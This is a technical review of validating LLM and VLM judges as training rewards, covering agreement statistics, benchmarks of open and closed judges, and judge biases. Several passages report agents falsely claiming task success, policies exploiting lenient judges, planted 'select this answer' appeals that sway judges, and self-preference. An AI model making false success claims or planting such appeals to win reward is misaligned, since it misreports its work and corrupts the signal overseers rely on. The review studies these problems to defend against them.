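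The choice of grouping can also change which judge appears best. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) combined four ways of grouping with three correlation coefficients. Any two of the twelve resulting measures ranked automatic evaluators differently, and the rankings diverged more when the two measures used different groupings.

### A sound validation sample

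The sample should resemble the outputs the judge will score in training. It should include several rollouts per prompt from the policy to be trained, because telling apart four images by the same generator is harder than telling a good generator from a bad one. The policy will change during training, so the sample also needs weaker and stronger outputs, for instance from an early version of the policy and from a better model. It needs enough failures to estimate how often the judge passes them. Results for close pairs and obvious pairs should stay separate, because high agreement on the obvious pairs can hide low agreement on the close ones.

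At least two people should rate every item independently, without seeing the judge's scores. A third rater makes it possible to leave one person out, as described below. For *Tiny Moves* (2026), the raters worked from the exact prompt that the model judge received. This removes one source of false disagreement, since a judge told to ignore style will seem wrong to raters who weren't told to. But it has a drawback when the scores are used as rewards. If the instructions don't mention a flaw such as a book's melted pages, raters who follow them literally will overlook it too. Also asking raters to judge overall quality, without the checklist, would catch this.

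Human ratings should be compared with the score that training will use as the reward. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) makes this point about judges that combine several decisions into one label, which can be wrong even when most of the decisions are right. For a checklist reward, people should therefore rate the whole image as well as answer the separate questions.

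Finally, the ratings used for validation must be separate from those used to tune the judge's instructions. If a developer tries ten versions of the instructions on the same images and keeps the best one, its score will be partly due to luck. The ratings should be split by prompt. If one image of a cup and a book is used for tuning and another image from the same prompt is used for validation, the test is no longer independent.

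If three people each rated four images for each of 100 prompts, they would produce 1,200 ratings covering 600 within-prompt pairs of images. Collecting these ratings is substantial work, but the judge gives far more verdicts in a training run.

### Agreement between people as the reference level

A judge's kappa is usually compared with the kappa between people rating the same items, because a value of 0.7 would be poor for counting cups but excellent for judging beauty. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a text benchmark, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and people and 0.76 between people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801. This rule is easier to satisfy when the human raters' kappas vary more.

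Researchers often describe agreement between human raters as a ceiling for the judge, but the two can be compared only if they are measured the same way. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) makes this comparison after correlating its raters with each other in pairs and its judge with the consensus of all three. A consensus is easier to agree with because it contains less noise than one person's ratings. Suppose raters share one underlying opinion, make independent errors and correlate with each other at 0.5. Another rater of the same quality would correlate at 0.61 with the average of three of them, and a judge that matched the shared opinion exactly would reach 0.87. A judge at 0.55 would seem to exceed the human level of 0.5, but it would agree with the average less than one more rater would.

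Averaging also raises the intraclass correlation. Tiwari reports 0.996 for the mean of nine raters, whose scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Nine raters with an average pairwise correlation of only 0.5 would still produce a mean with a reliability of about 0.90. The single-rater version of the intraclass correlation describes how much two people agree. Versions also differ in whether they penalise a constant offset between raters.

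Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure that avoids the unequal comparison. It needs at least three raters and typically 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, compute how well the judge matches the remaining raters, and how well the omitted rater matches them.
2. Count the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the omitted rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
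3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the rater's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every rater and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose three people give an image 4, 4 and 3, and the judge gives it a 4. With the third rater left out, the judge matches both remaining scores and the omitted rater matches neither, so the judge wins. With the first rater left out, both match one of the two remaining scores, which is a tie. Suppose that over 100 images, the judge does better than this first rater on 25, the rater does better on 20, and 55 are ties. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.80 and the rater's is 0.75. The difference of 0.05 is not significant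 without a margin (*t* = −0.74). With a margin of ε = 0.1, the judge passes before the correction (*t* = −2.23, *p* = 0.014). With ε = 0.2, a judge five percentage points behind the rater would get the same *t* value. A pass therefore means that the judge is not worse than a person by more than ε, which the developer chooses.

The test requires raters who scored many of the same items, which crowdsourced preference data seldom include. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters. By default it allows disagreement to rise by 10%, so if the human ratings have an alpha of 0.5, alpha may fall to 0.45 when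 the judge's ratings are included. About 100 items were often enough.

Omar and colleagues recommend testing whether a judge is as good as one more human rater only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. Alpha was 0.12 in their data on preferences between generated images and 0.04 for generated videos, so the test sets a very low standard for reward judges on such data.

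Either test still has the pooling problem if its items are scores from many prompts. Using within-prompt comparisons as the items would fix that. A harder problem is that humans and models make different kinds of errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) argues that agreement coefficients assume interchangeable raters whose errors are random. A person who makes occasional mistakes and a judge that passes every melted book can produce the same kappa, but a policy can learn to exploit only the judge's consistent error.

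### When raters legitimately differ

Low agreement between raters sometimes comes from carelessness or vague instructions, which better training and clearer questions can fix. But attentive raters may also disagree about whether a reading corner looks cosy. Using the majority vote then treats one opinion as correct when the question has no single correct answer.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace part of the problem to forced choices. Someone who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must still pick one, and people may tend toward one answer while models tend toward the other. Raters can record their doubt if they are given a "maybe" option or allowed to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In the paper's simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the selection of a judge more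 than changing the agreement measure did. In a test on toxic comments, the judge selected using the usual measures performed 34% worse than the one selected using measures that allowed for several reasonable answers.

Guerdan and colleagues' argument suggests keeping the full distribution of votes when evaluating a reward judge. If nine of ten raters prefer the first image, the judge should prefer it too. If five prefer each, either order is defensible, and the two rewards should ideally be nearly equal. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends splitting results by how uncertain people were, since a single overall correlation can hide poor performance on the clear cases. When groups disagree, such as designers and ordinary users, the developer has to decide whose preferences the policy should serve. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately for each group, because a judge can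 pass it by following the larger one.

### How certain is the figure?

Fifty images yield 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. If the judge orders 70% of them correctly, the textbook formula for independent observations gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. That margin is far too small because the pairs are not independent. Each image appears in 49 pairs, so one misjudged image can put dozens of pairs in the wrong order. If the 50 images came from ten prompts with five images each, only 100 of the pairs would compare images from the same prompt.

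The bootstrap gives a more realistic interval. From a sample of 100 prompts, a program draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all images and ratings for each drawn prompt together, recomputes the agreement, and repeats this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling single images is acceptable only if each comes from a different prompt. Tiwari resampled 300 answers to 100 questions one by one, so the reported interval for Llama-3-8B, from 0.145 to 0.405, may be too narrow.

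The video judge's 65.5% figure is based on 600 pairs from 100 examples. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about four points. If the judge tended to get all six pairs from an example right or wrong together, the margin would be about nine points. The real margin is probably between the two.

Using 5,000 prompts, Landesberg found a within-prompt correlation of 0.267, with an interval from 0.234 to 0.297 computed by resampling whole prompts. Because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, 100 prompts would give a margin of roughly 0.22, barely enough to distinguish such a judge from one with no within-prompt signal. Comparing two judges is usually easier. If both score the same images, taking the difference between them in every resample largely cancels out the effect of prompt difficulty.

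## How closely do open-weight judges agree with people?

The same open-weight model can agree closely with people on one task and barely at all on another. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, reached a kappa of 0.84 with human raters when it compared short instructions for a robot. On recorded runs of computer-using agents, its kappa was about 0.65 overall and about 0.15 on the hardest runs, as estimated from its published recalls. Choosing a judge therefore requires looking at what the raters and the judge did in each study.

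### Comparing robot instructions

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *R³*, trained a VLM to direct a robot arm that pushes coloured blocks around a table. At each step, the VLM looks at the scene, reasons in text and issues a short instruction such as "move the blue cube right". A separate controller, which stays fixed during training, turns the instruction into movement. The reward depends on how well the instruction matches one that an expert gave in the same situation. (The expert was another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash.)

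The judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gives a score of 1 if the two instructions mean the same in equivalent words, 0.5 if only an adverb such as "slightly" differs, 0.25 if they differ but would move the same block to the same place, and 0 otherwise. To validate it, Wu, Qu and colleagues generated one response to each of 100 prompts with the untrained policy and had three people score the responses on the same scale. They treated the majority score as correct and also tested two closed models for comparison.

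| Compared with the human majority | Same score | Kappa | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator (average of three) | 94.7% | 0.911 | 0.975 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 0.880 | 0.985 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91% | 0.842 | 0.974 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 90% | 0.837 | 0.984 |

The annotators' figures overstate their agreement because each annotator's own scores helped determine the majority. An average of 94.7% means that 16 of the 300 scores differed from the majority. If no item split three ways, two annotators agreed with each other on only about 89% of items on average. The models' figures are too close to rank, since 90% on 100 items has a margin of error of about six points. Wu, Qu and colleagues conclude that the reward is insensitive to the choice of judge. The data fit that conclusion, but the sample is too small to rule out modest differences.

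Qwen's Pearson correlation is higher than the average annotator's, although its kappa is lower. All ten of its disagreements are between 0 and 0.25, the smallest step on the scale, so they hardly affect Pearson's correlation. Only the choice between 0 and 0.25 requires the judge to use the image, because it can award 1 and 0.5 by comparing the two sentences. The 90% agreement therefore combines an easy text comparison with a harder visual judgment, and every disagreement occurred in the visual part. Wu, Qu and colleagues found most of these cases ambiguous even for people. The one clear failure was that the judge sometimes confused the red pentagon with the red moon.

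The training algorithm reduces the effect of such errors. Wu, Qu and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. If eleven of 12 responses in a group score 0 and one wrongly scores 0.25, that response's advantage is 0.23, ignoring a separate penalty for short responses. A single exact match would get 0.92. Standard GRPO would give 3.32 in both cases.

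A second task, packing groceries with two robot arms, involved no judge. The robot accepts only a limited set of commands, so a program can check whether the instruction is identical to the expert's.

### Scoring robot videos

Judging a whole video without a reference answer is harder. In *ROBOALIGN-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model that predicts what a robot's camera will show as the robot acts. Their judge scores each predicted video from 0 to 10 by adding up points for six qualities, including following the instruction, completing the task and obeying basic physics. It sees the instruction, the initial frame and eight frames from the video.

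They compared eight general-purpose models with human scores on 50 videos, along with a judge that they had fine-tuned for the task.

| Judge | Weights | Pearson | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 0.75 | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 0.72 | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 0.70 | 69.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | 0.68 | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | open | 0.58 | 62.4% |
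| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open | 0.52 | 58.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | open | 0.49 | 56.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | open | 0.44 | 53.2% |
| RoboAlign-Judge (fine-tuned) | – | 0.89 | 87.6% |

All four open models did worse than all four closed ones, and the weakest open model was barely better than guessing. But the open models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how well a large open model could do.

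Wu, Li and colleagues built their own judge by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on annotated robot videos. They chose this model for its accuracy and because it writes out its reasoning without special prompting, accepts many frames and has downloadable weights. Before fine-tuning, it put nearly four pairs in ten in the wrong order, so their choice doesn't show that the original model was good enough to supply rewards.

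By one estimate, GPT-4.1 would give a wrong training signal for about 26% of pairs. This holds only if the judge is as accurate at comparing videos of the same instruction as it was on this sample, where most pairs may compare different tasks.

The errors reported for individual qualities also need caution. The untuned Qwen model's average error for temporal consistency is given as 1.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The error couldn't exceed 1 if all the model's scores were within the scale, so either some were outside it or the figure is wrong.

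### Judging long computer tasks

Sun and colleagues built OSReward to measure how well VLMs judge agents' runs. A run can contain a hundred steps, and the agent may report success when it has failed. They set up websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows computers with realistic files and applications. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions, and other annotators checked them and approved about 800. Agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then tried to carry out the approved instructions.

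Six graduate students in computer science labelled the runs. They read every screenshot, thought and action, and counted a correct answer as a failure if the agent had guessed it instead of finding it. Three students labelled each run, and all three agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the rest and discarded 109 runs with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures.

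Any two annotators agreed on 83.3% of runs. Sun and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797, which they call "calibrated", but the standard formula would give about 0.66 for this level of agreement and a similar mix of labels. If all the discarded runs were disputed, the average annotator matched the final label on roughly 89% to 94% of the remaining runs, depending on how often the reviewers sided with the majority.

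Sun and colleagues tested 27 models with the same prompt. Each model received the task, the last five screenshots, and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and had to answer "success" or "fail". The table shows ten of the models, and its last two columns cover a hard subset of 284 runs.

| Judge | Weights | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy, hard subset | Failures caught, hard subset |
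|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 87.0% | 96.6% | 79.8% | 57.0% | 44.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | open | 85.9% | 95.5% | 79.2% | 54.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open | 85.8% | 95.2% | 78.6% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | open | 82.2% | 92.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% | 36.9% |
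| Qwen3.5-122B | open | 79.6% | 96.8% | 66.4% | 39.4% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | open | 77.1% | 99.8% | 59.9% | 36.2% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | open | 74.0% | 99.1% | 54.9% | 31.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | open | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 1.5% |

The best open judge, Kimi-K2.5, was less than four points behind the best closed one in overall accuracy. Its detection rate for failures was nearly ten points lower, but it partly offset this by accepting more of the successes. Model size was a poor guide to quality, since Qwen3-VL-8B outperformed the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and Qwen3.5-35B outperformed Qwen3.5-122B. Generation mattered more, as all three Qwen3.5 models in the table outperformed all three Qwen3-VL models.

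### Leniency

Sun and colleagues describe 90% accuracy as a common minimum for a training reward, but even a judge near that level can reward many failures. If an agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts and each judge's recalls were the same as on OSReward, about 33% of the runs that Claude Opus 4.8 marked as successful would be failures. The share would be 47% for Kimi-K2.5 and 65% for Qwen3-VL-235B.

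Across all judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, and the ratio was still about two to one for the strongest judges. Sun and colleagues used a strong VLM to sort the errors by type and had people check the results. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge had accepted a run that stopped before the task was complete. This was the most common error for every judge, accounting for at least 48% of its mistakes. A few closed models tended to reject successful runs instead. GPT-5.2, for example, caught 92.2% of failures but accepted only 73.0% of successes.

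One task required the agent to run "git status". The command never appeared on the screen, but the agent's account of its work sounded complete. In another task, an agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file. The formula returned zero, although the visible source data contained nonzero numbers.

The hard subset consists mostly of runs on which the annotators disagreed, and Sun and colleagues raised its share of failures to 70%. Every judge's accuracy fell by 20 to 43 points, to an average of 52%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%. A judge that marked every run a failure would get the same score, though it would never reward a success.

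When three annotators split on a run, either one or two of them match the final label, so the average annotator is right at most two-thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 is at about that level, so these low figures don't show that the best judges are worse than people. Qwen3-VL-235B's result is much more worrying, because it identified only 5 of the 198 failures. An agent trained with this judge would receive almost the same reward for a convincing failure as for finishing a task.

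The best open models may make errors partly because their threshold for calling a run a success is too low. On the hard subset, the mean of recall on successes and recall on failures is 67.9% for Qwen3.5-397B, 67.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. With only 86 successes in the subset, these differences are too small to be meaningful. Qwen3.5-397B distinguishes successes from failures about as well as the closed models but passes many more of both. Requiring a higher probability of "success" before passing a run might correct this, but Sun and colleagues didn't test it.

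### What the judges rely on

Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time to find out what determines a verdict. Showing the last three screenshots instead of five, or the first one and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a point. Varying the number of screenshots from one to 16 changed each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no consistent trend.

Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changing 22.7% of verdicts. The accuracy loss was several times larger for web tasks, where what the agent typed often doesn't appear in the final screenshots. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts.

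Sun and colleagues conclude that the judges are lenient because they rely on the agent's account, and a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success reads like a successful one. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The agent's account is also the only record of most steps in a long run, so even a careful judge would lose accuracy without it. A more direct test would change only the agent's closing claim. The judging prompt already warned that the history might contain false claims of success, so a general warning isn't enough to prevent the error. Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly asking the judge to verify that the task is complete, but leave this to future work.

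Tests on OSWorld, an older benchmark with a checking program for each desktop task, showed the same leniency. In 88% of the disagreements between eight judges and these programs, the judge passed a run that the program failed. For runs longer than 16 steps, agreement fell from 76% to 57%. The programs make mistakes too, so the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher.

The judges were also poor at grading how well a task was done. For successful runs, annotators rated whether the agent avoided unwanted side effects and how direct its route was. GPT-5.5, the best judge on this test, ranked better runs above worse ones 66.7% of the time, counting ties as half correct. For side effects, judges tended to give the top rating regardless of what the agent had done. A judge that is adequate for pass-or-fail decisions may therefore be much less reliable for finer scores.

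### Repeated verdicts

When Sun and colleagues ran the same judges on the same inputs with some randomness in the choice of tokens, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed. Overall accuracy stayed about the same because the changes went in both directions. Minor changes to the screenshots altered 5% to 7% of verdicts, even without this randomness. Removing the randomness therefore makes a judge give the same verdict each time it sees an identical input, but doesn't make borderline verdicts more reliable.

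Stable accuracy is enough for a benchmark, which averages over many runs, but in training every verdict counts separately. If the judge mistakenly passes one of 16 failed attempts at the same task, standard GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +3.87.

Letting judges reason for longer helped weaker models most, improving Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.8 points and Qwen3.5-397B by 0.9. Combining judges didn't help much because they tended to fail on the same runs.

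### Cost

Open-weight judges weren't always cheaper than closed ones. At the prices in Sun and colleagues' cost table, judging all 1,019 runs cost $20.37 with Kimi-K2.5 and $7.96 with Qwen3.5-397B, compared with $2.02 with the closed Gemini 3 Flash, which was at least as accurate as either. The table lists $86.04 for Claude Opus 4.8, while the paper's text gives about $100.

Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task needs 51,200 verdicts. They estimate that these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. At the prices above, they would cost about $1,000 with Kimi-K2.5, $400 with Qwen3.5-397B and $100 with Gemini 3 Flash. A lab that runs an open model on its own machines pays for computing time instead, so its cost depends on how fully it uses those machines. Sun and colleagues also trained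 a small, nine-billion-parameter open judge for this task, which scored 86.1% at a listed cost of $1.36.

### Why the results differ

The robot-instruction judge only had to compare one or two sentences with a reference answer. The computer-use judges had no reference and had to decide whether a long series of actions had produced the right result. People found this harder too. All three annotators gave the same score to about 84% of the robot instructions, again assuming no three-way splits. They agreed unanimously on only 75% of the computer runs, even though they had two labels to choose from instead of four scores.

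Studies that compare whole images or videos find lower agreement than a kappa of 0.84 might suggest. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had a pairwise accuracy on robot videos close to the 65.5% of Shao and colleagues' video judge, and the best scoring format for image edits reached about 75%. These percentages can't be compared directly with accuracy on pass-or-fail judgments, where a judge can do well if most cases are clear. In a pairwise test, ranking two nearly equal videos in the wrong order counts as a full error.

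The choice of samples matters just as much. Wu, Qu and colleagues used responses from their untrained policy, with whatever mistakes it happened to make, while OSReward's hard subset contains runs chosen for their difficulty. Reinforcement learning can shift a policy's outputs from the first kind towards the second, because it rewards any failure that the judge mistakes for a success. Agreement on ordinary outputs is therefore a reasonable estimate for the start of training. Agreement on the hard subset gives some indication of what may happen later, but it isn't a forecast, because none of those runs came from a policy trained against the judges being tested.

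The age of the models also limits comparisons. GPT-4o was the second-best general-purpose judge of robot videos but ranked only 22nd of the 27 judges on OSReward. The gap between open and closed models in the robot-video study may therefore be weak evidence about current models.

### How to choose a judge

These studies suggest the following procedure, for which a team needs its own human ratings of outputs from the policy it plans to train:

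1. Use a program for everything it can check, as Wu, Qu and colleagues did for grocery packing. If a reference answer exists, give it to the judge.
2. Shortlist recent open models of different sizes from at least two families. Include a strong closed model to show whether a poor result comes from the open models or from the task.
3. Add difficult failures to the sample, such as runs in which the agent claims success too early, or images that contain every requested object but have an obvious defect.
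4. Test each judge with the exact prompt, number of frames and scoring method that training will use. Measure within-prompt pairwise accuracy for scores and both recalls for pass or fail.
5. Calculate what share of passes would go to failures at the policy's current success rate. If the judge accepts 95% of successes and the policy succeeds 20% of the time, the judge must catch at least 76% of failures for half of the passes to be correct. If the policy succeeds only 5% of the time, it must catch 95%. None of the 27 judges on OSReward caught that many, so a weak policy may need easier tasks first.
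6. Run the judge several times on the same outputs, then remove the image and the text in turn. If the verdicts hardly change without the image, the judge is probably relying on the prompt or on the agent's own account.
7. Multiply the price per verdict by the number of verdicts in the planned run. Among judges whose results are too close to separate, take the cheapest one that the team can keep unchanged throughout training.

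The team should set its minimum requirements before looking at the results. If no judge meets them, even the one with the highest agreement would give the policy an unreliable reward. The team can instead ask the judge a narrower question, collect ratings to train a better judge, or limit training to tasks that a program can check.

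## Which biases do the judges have, and do different judges share them?

A judge is biased if a feature that doesn't affect quality changes its scores. Researchers can measure this bias by having the judge score two versions of the same output that differ only in that feature. For example, to test whether a judge favours strong colours, a team could take 100 images of a cup to the left of a book, make a copy of each with stronger colours, and ask people to compare the two. If people find the copies no better but the judge scores them 0.3 points higher on average, that difference is the bias. Comparing colourful and pale images from the policy's ordinary output wouldn't isolate the bias, because the colourful images might also be better drawn.

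A judge that gives every image a 4 would pass this test, so the team also needs nearly identical copies that break the instruction, such as one with the cup moved to the right of the book. The judge should score these lower.

GRPO cancels any bonus shared equally by all the images for a prompt, so a judge's preference for strong colours affects training only when some of those images are more colourful than others. When they are, training makes strong colours more common. Some biases appear only in outputs that training has already pushed towards high scores, so tests on ordinary outputs can't find every bias.

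### Convincing text that contradicts the image

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judges that compare two written answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the image didn't show the name, while the other invented one and claimed that it appeared on a bench. The judge picked the second answer. When asked the question directly, the same model replied that the name couldn't be determined.

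To measure this informativeness bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. They then compared the judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy when people preferred the less informative one. The table shows the difference in percentage points on one benchmark, before and after the researchers made the answers equally long.

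| Judge | Original answers | Equal length |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 |

Length therefore explains only part of the effect. On a second benchmark, the gaps ranged from 32 to 61 points originally and from 26 to 46 points at equal length.

People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs, and GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66.5%. Together with the 59-point gap, these figures imply that GPT-4o was right about 85% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. The second kind of pair might be harder, since this design doesn't hold the answer fixed and change one feature of it. But difficulty alone would push accuracy towards the 50% expected from guessing, so it can't explain a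 figure as low as 26%.

Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point, and none of the six judges in this comparison lost more than three points on the same benchmark. Much of their apparent skill came from the fact that the more informative answer was usually right. When Zou and colleagues balanced the pairs where it was right with those where it was wrong, accuracy dropped to around 55%. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the bias toward informative answers may be smaller in current models.

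When the judge first corrected the candidate answers against the image and then compared the originals with the corrected version, the bias fell by up to 17% and performance improved by up to 9.8%.

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing a single feature. The researchers had a model alter only the visual details in correct answers, such as a colour, a count or a position, while keeping the reasoning and the fluent style. A reliable judge should score the original higher. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to do so in 30.5% of comparisons, and Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model built for judging, failed in 23.5%. These failures include ties, so the judges didn't necessarily prefer the false answer every time, but GRPO still doesn't favour the correct answer when the scores are tied.

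Park and colleagues also put visual questions directly to the judges, to separate poor vision from poor judging.

| Judge | Error, and wrong when asked directly | Error, although right when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Judge trained on altered answers | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Each judge could answer the direct question in more than half of the cases it got wrong. The untrained judges recognised altered answers more than 80% of the time when those answers also contained faulty reasoning. A test set full of answers that are wrong in several ways can therefore make a judge's vision look better than it is.

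Both studies concern written answers, so they apply most directly to agents, whose runs include a written account of what the agent did. The same weakness would help explain why Sun and colleagues found judges lenient towards unfinished runs. Image generators write no such account, and neither study measured how judges score generated images.

### Order, length and planted instructions

A judge that compares two outputs may prefer one because it comes first or second. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with answers meant to help blind or partially sighted people understand videos. They showed seven judges every pair in both orders and recorded how often a judge made the same kind of choice both times.

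The position test paired a reference answer with a version in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had inserted an error. The length test paired it with a version that had the same meaning but was 114 to 138 characters longer on average. In another test, the two answers differed only in a short appeal such as "select this answer". In the self-preference test, the judge chose between the reference answer and its own. All figures are percentages of pairs.

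| Judge | First place twice | Second place twice | Longer answer | Answer with appeal | Own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 9.4 | 94.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2 | 18.1 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.3 | 50.5 | 30.2 | 47.2 | 87.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 14.9 | 20.6 | 66.7 | 53.2 | 67.1 |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 17.4 | 13.2 | 80.3 | 59.9 | 70.7 |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 21.3 | 19.3 | 52.5 | 60.4 | 68.9 |
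| Kimi-VL-A3B | 11.1 | 51.6 | 19.2 | 33.5 | 14.8 |

A judge that guessed would produce each pattern 25% of the time, so Youtu-VL-4B's figures of 21% and 19% for the two positions are more a sign of guessing than of position bias. Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL-8B clearly preferred the second position. A team can remove this effect by running both orders and counting contradictory choices as ties, but this doubles the number of judge calls, and more than half of these two judges' comparisons would then provide no reward signal.

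Position affects only pairwise rewards, but length and planted instructions can also affect direct scores, and a policy can learn to use both. The five open-weight judges, all much smaller than the closed models, were swayed by the planted appeal in 34% to 60% of pairs. An agent that happened to write such a sentence in its final message could gain reward without doing the task any better. A program can strip such sentences from text, but words drawn inside an image are harder to remove.

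The judges didn't all share these surface biases. MiniCPM preferred the longer answer in four out of five pairs, while Kimi-VL did so less often than chance. Adding a second judge can therefore help reduce length bias if testing shows that the two judges have different length preferences.

### When only the presentation changes

Judges of agents and robots usually receive a selection of frames, which can be arranged in different ways. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of such choices with GridWM-Judge, a set of simulated runs in simple grid worlds where an agent moves between rooms, opens doors and avoids hazards. The simulator records whether each run succeeded, so the correct verdict is known.

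For every successful run, they also made a failed one by changing something in the world and replaying the same actions. A good judge should accept the successful run and reject the failed one. It should also give the same verdict when only the order of the numbered frames, the visual style or the prompt wording changes.

The judges received the frames either combined in one image or as separate images. The table shows five of the ten judges.

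| Judge | Successes accepted, combined / separate | Pairs told apart, combined / separate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% / 67% | 67% / 67% |
| GPT-4o | 28% / 78% | 22% / 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50% / 72% | 36% / 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% / 6% | 6% / 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% / 67% | 0% / 0% |

GPT-4o seems to have improved greatly with separate images. Across the ten judges, the average share of pairs they told apart rose from 16% to 34%. Five judges improved and none got worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.063). The prompt wording and other conditions also differed between the two formats, so the layout may not have caused the improvement. Most of the percentages are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests each judge saw only about 18 pairs.

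The tests of frame order, visual noise and style were similarly inconclusive. Some changes made verdicts worse and others made them better, but none of the 180 comparisons remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Presentation could still affect verdicts, since small samples can miss sizeable effects, but the data don't support a general rule such as "always use separate images".

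The table shows why consistency is not enough. GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent between the two formats because it rejected nearly everything. Qwen3-235B accepted two-thirds of the successes, but it did not reject the matching failure for any success it accepted.

A larger test with 432 pairs, in which the judges also received reference material, gave firmer results. GPT-5.4 told 32% of the pairs apart and Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 9%. In a comparison on 98 pairs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with an exact description of the world's state, and the share GPT-5.4 could tell apart rose from 47% to 77%. Much of its difficulty therefore came from reading the pictures, and better formatting alone may not solve that problem.

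### Own outputs, related models and similar mistakes

In VIABLE, GPT-5.4 chose its own answer over the reference answer in 94.2% of pairs. Zhao and colleagues call this self-preference, but the test didn't control for answer quality. GPT-5.4's answers may often have been better than the references, and an unbiased judge would then have chosen them too. Kimi-VL chose its own answer only 14.8% of the time, perhaps because its answers were worse.

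Showing the same pairs to other judges or to people would help separate the two explanations. If GPT-5.4 picks its own answer in 94% of pairs, its self-preference is at most a few percentage points if people pick that answer in 90% of pairs, but serious if they pick it in only 50%.

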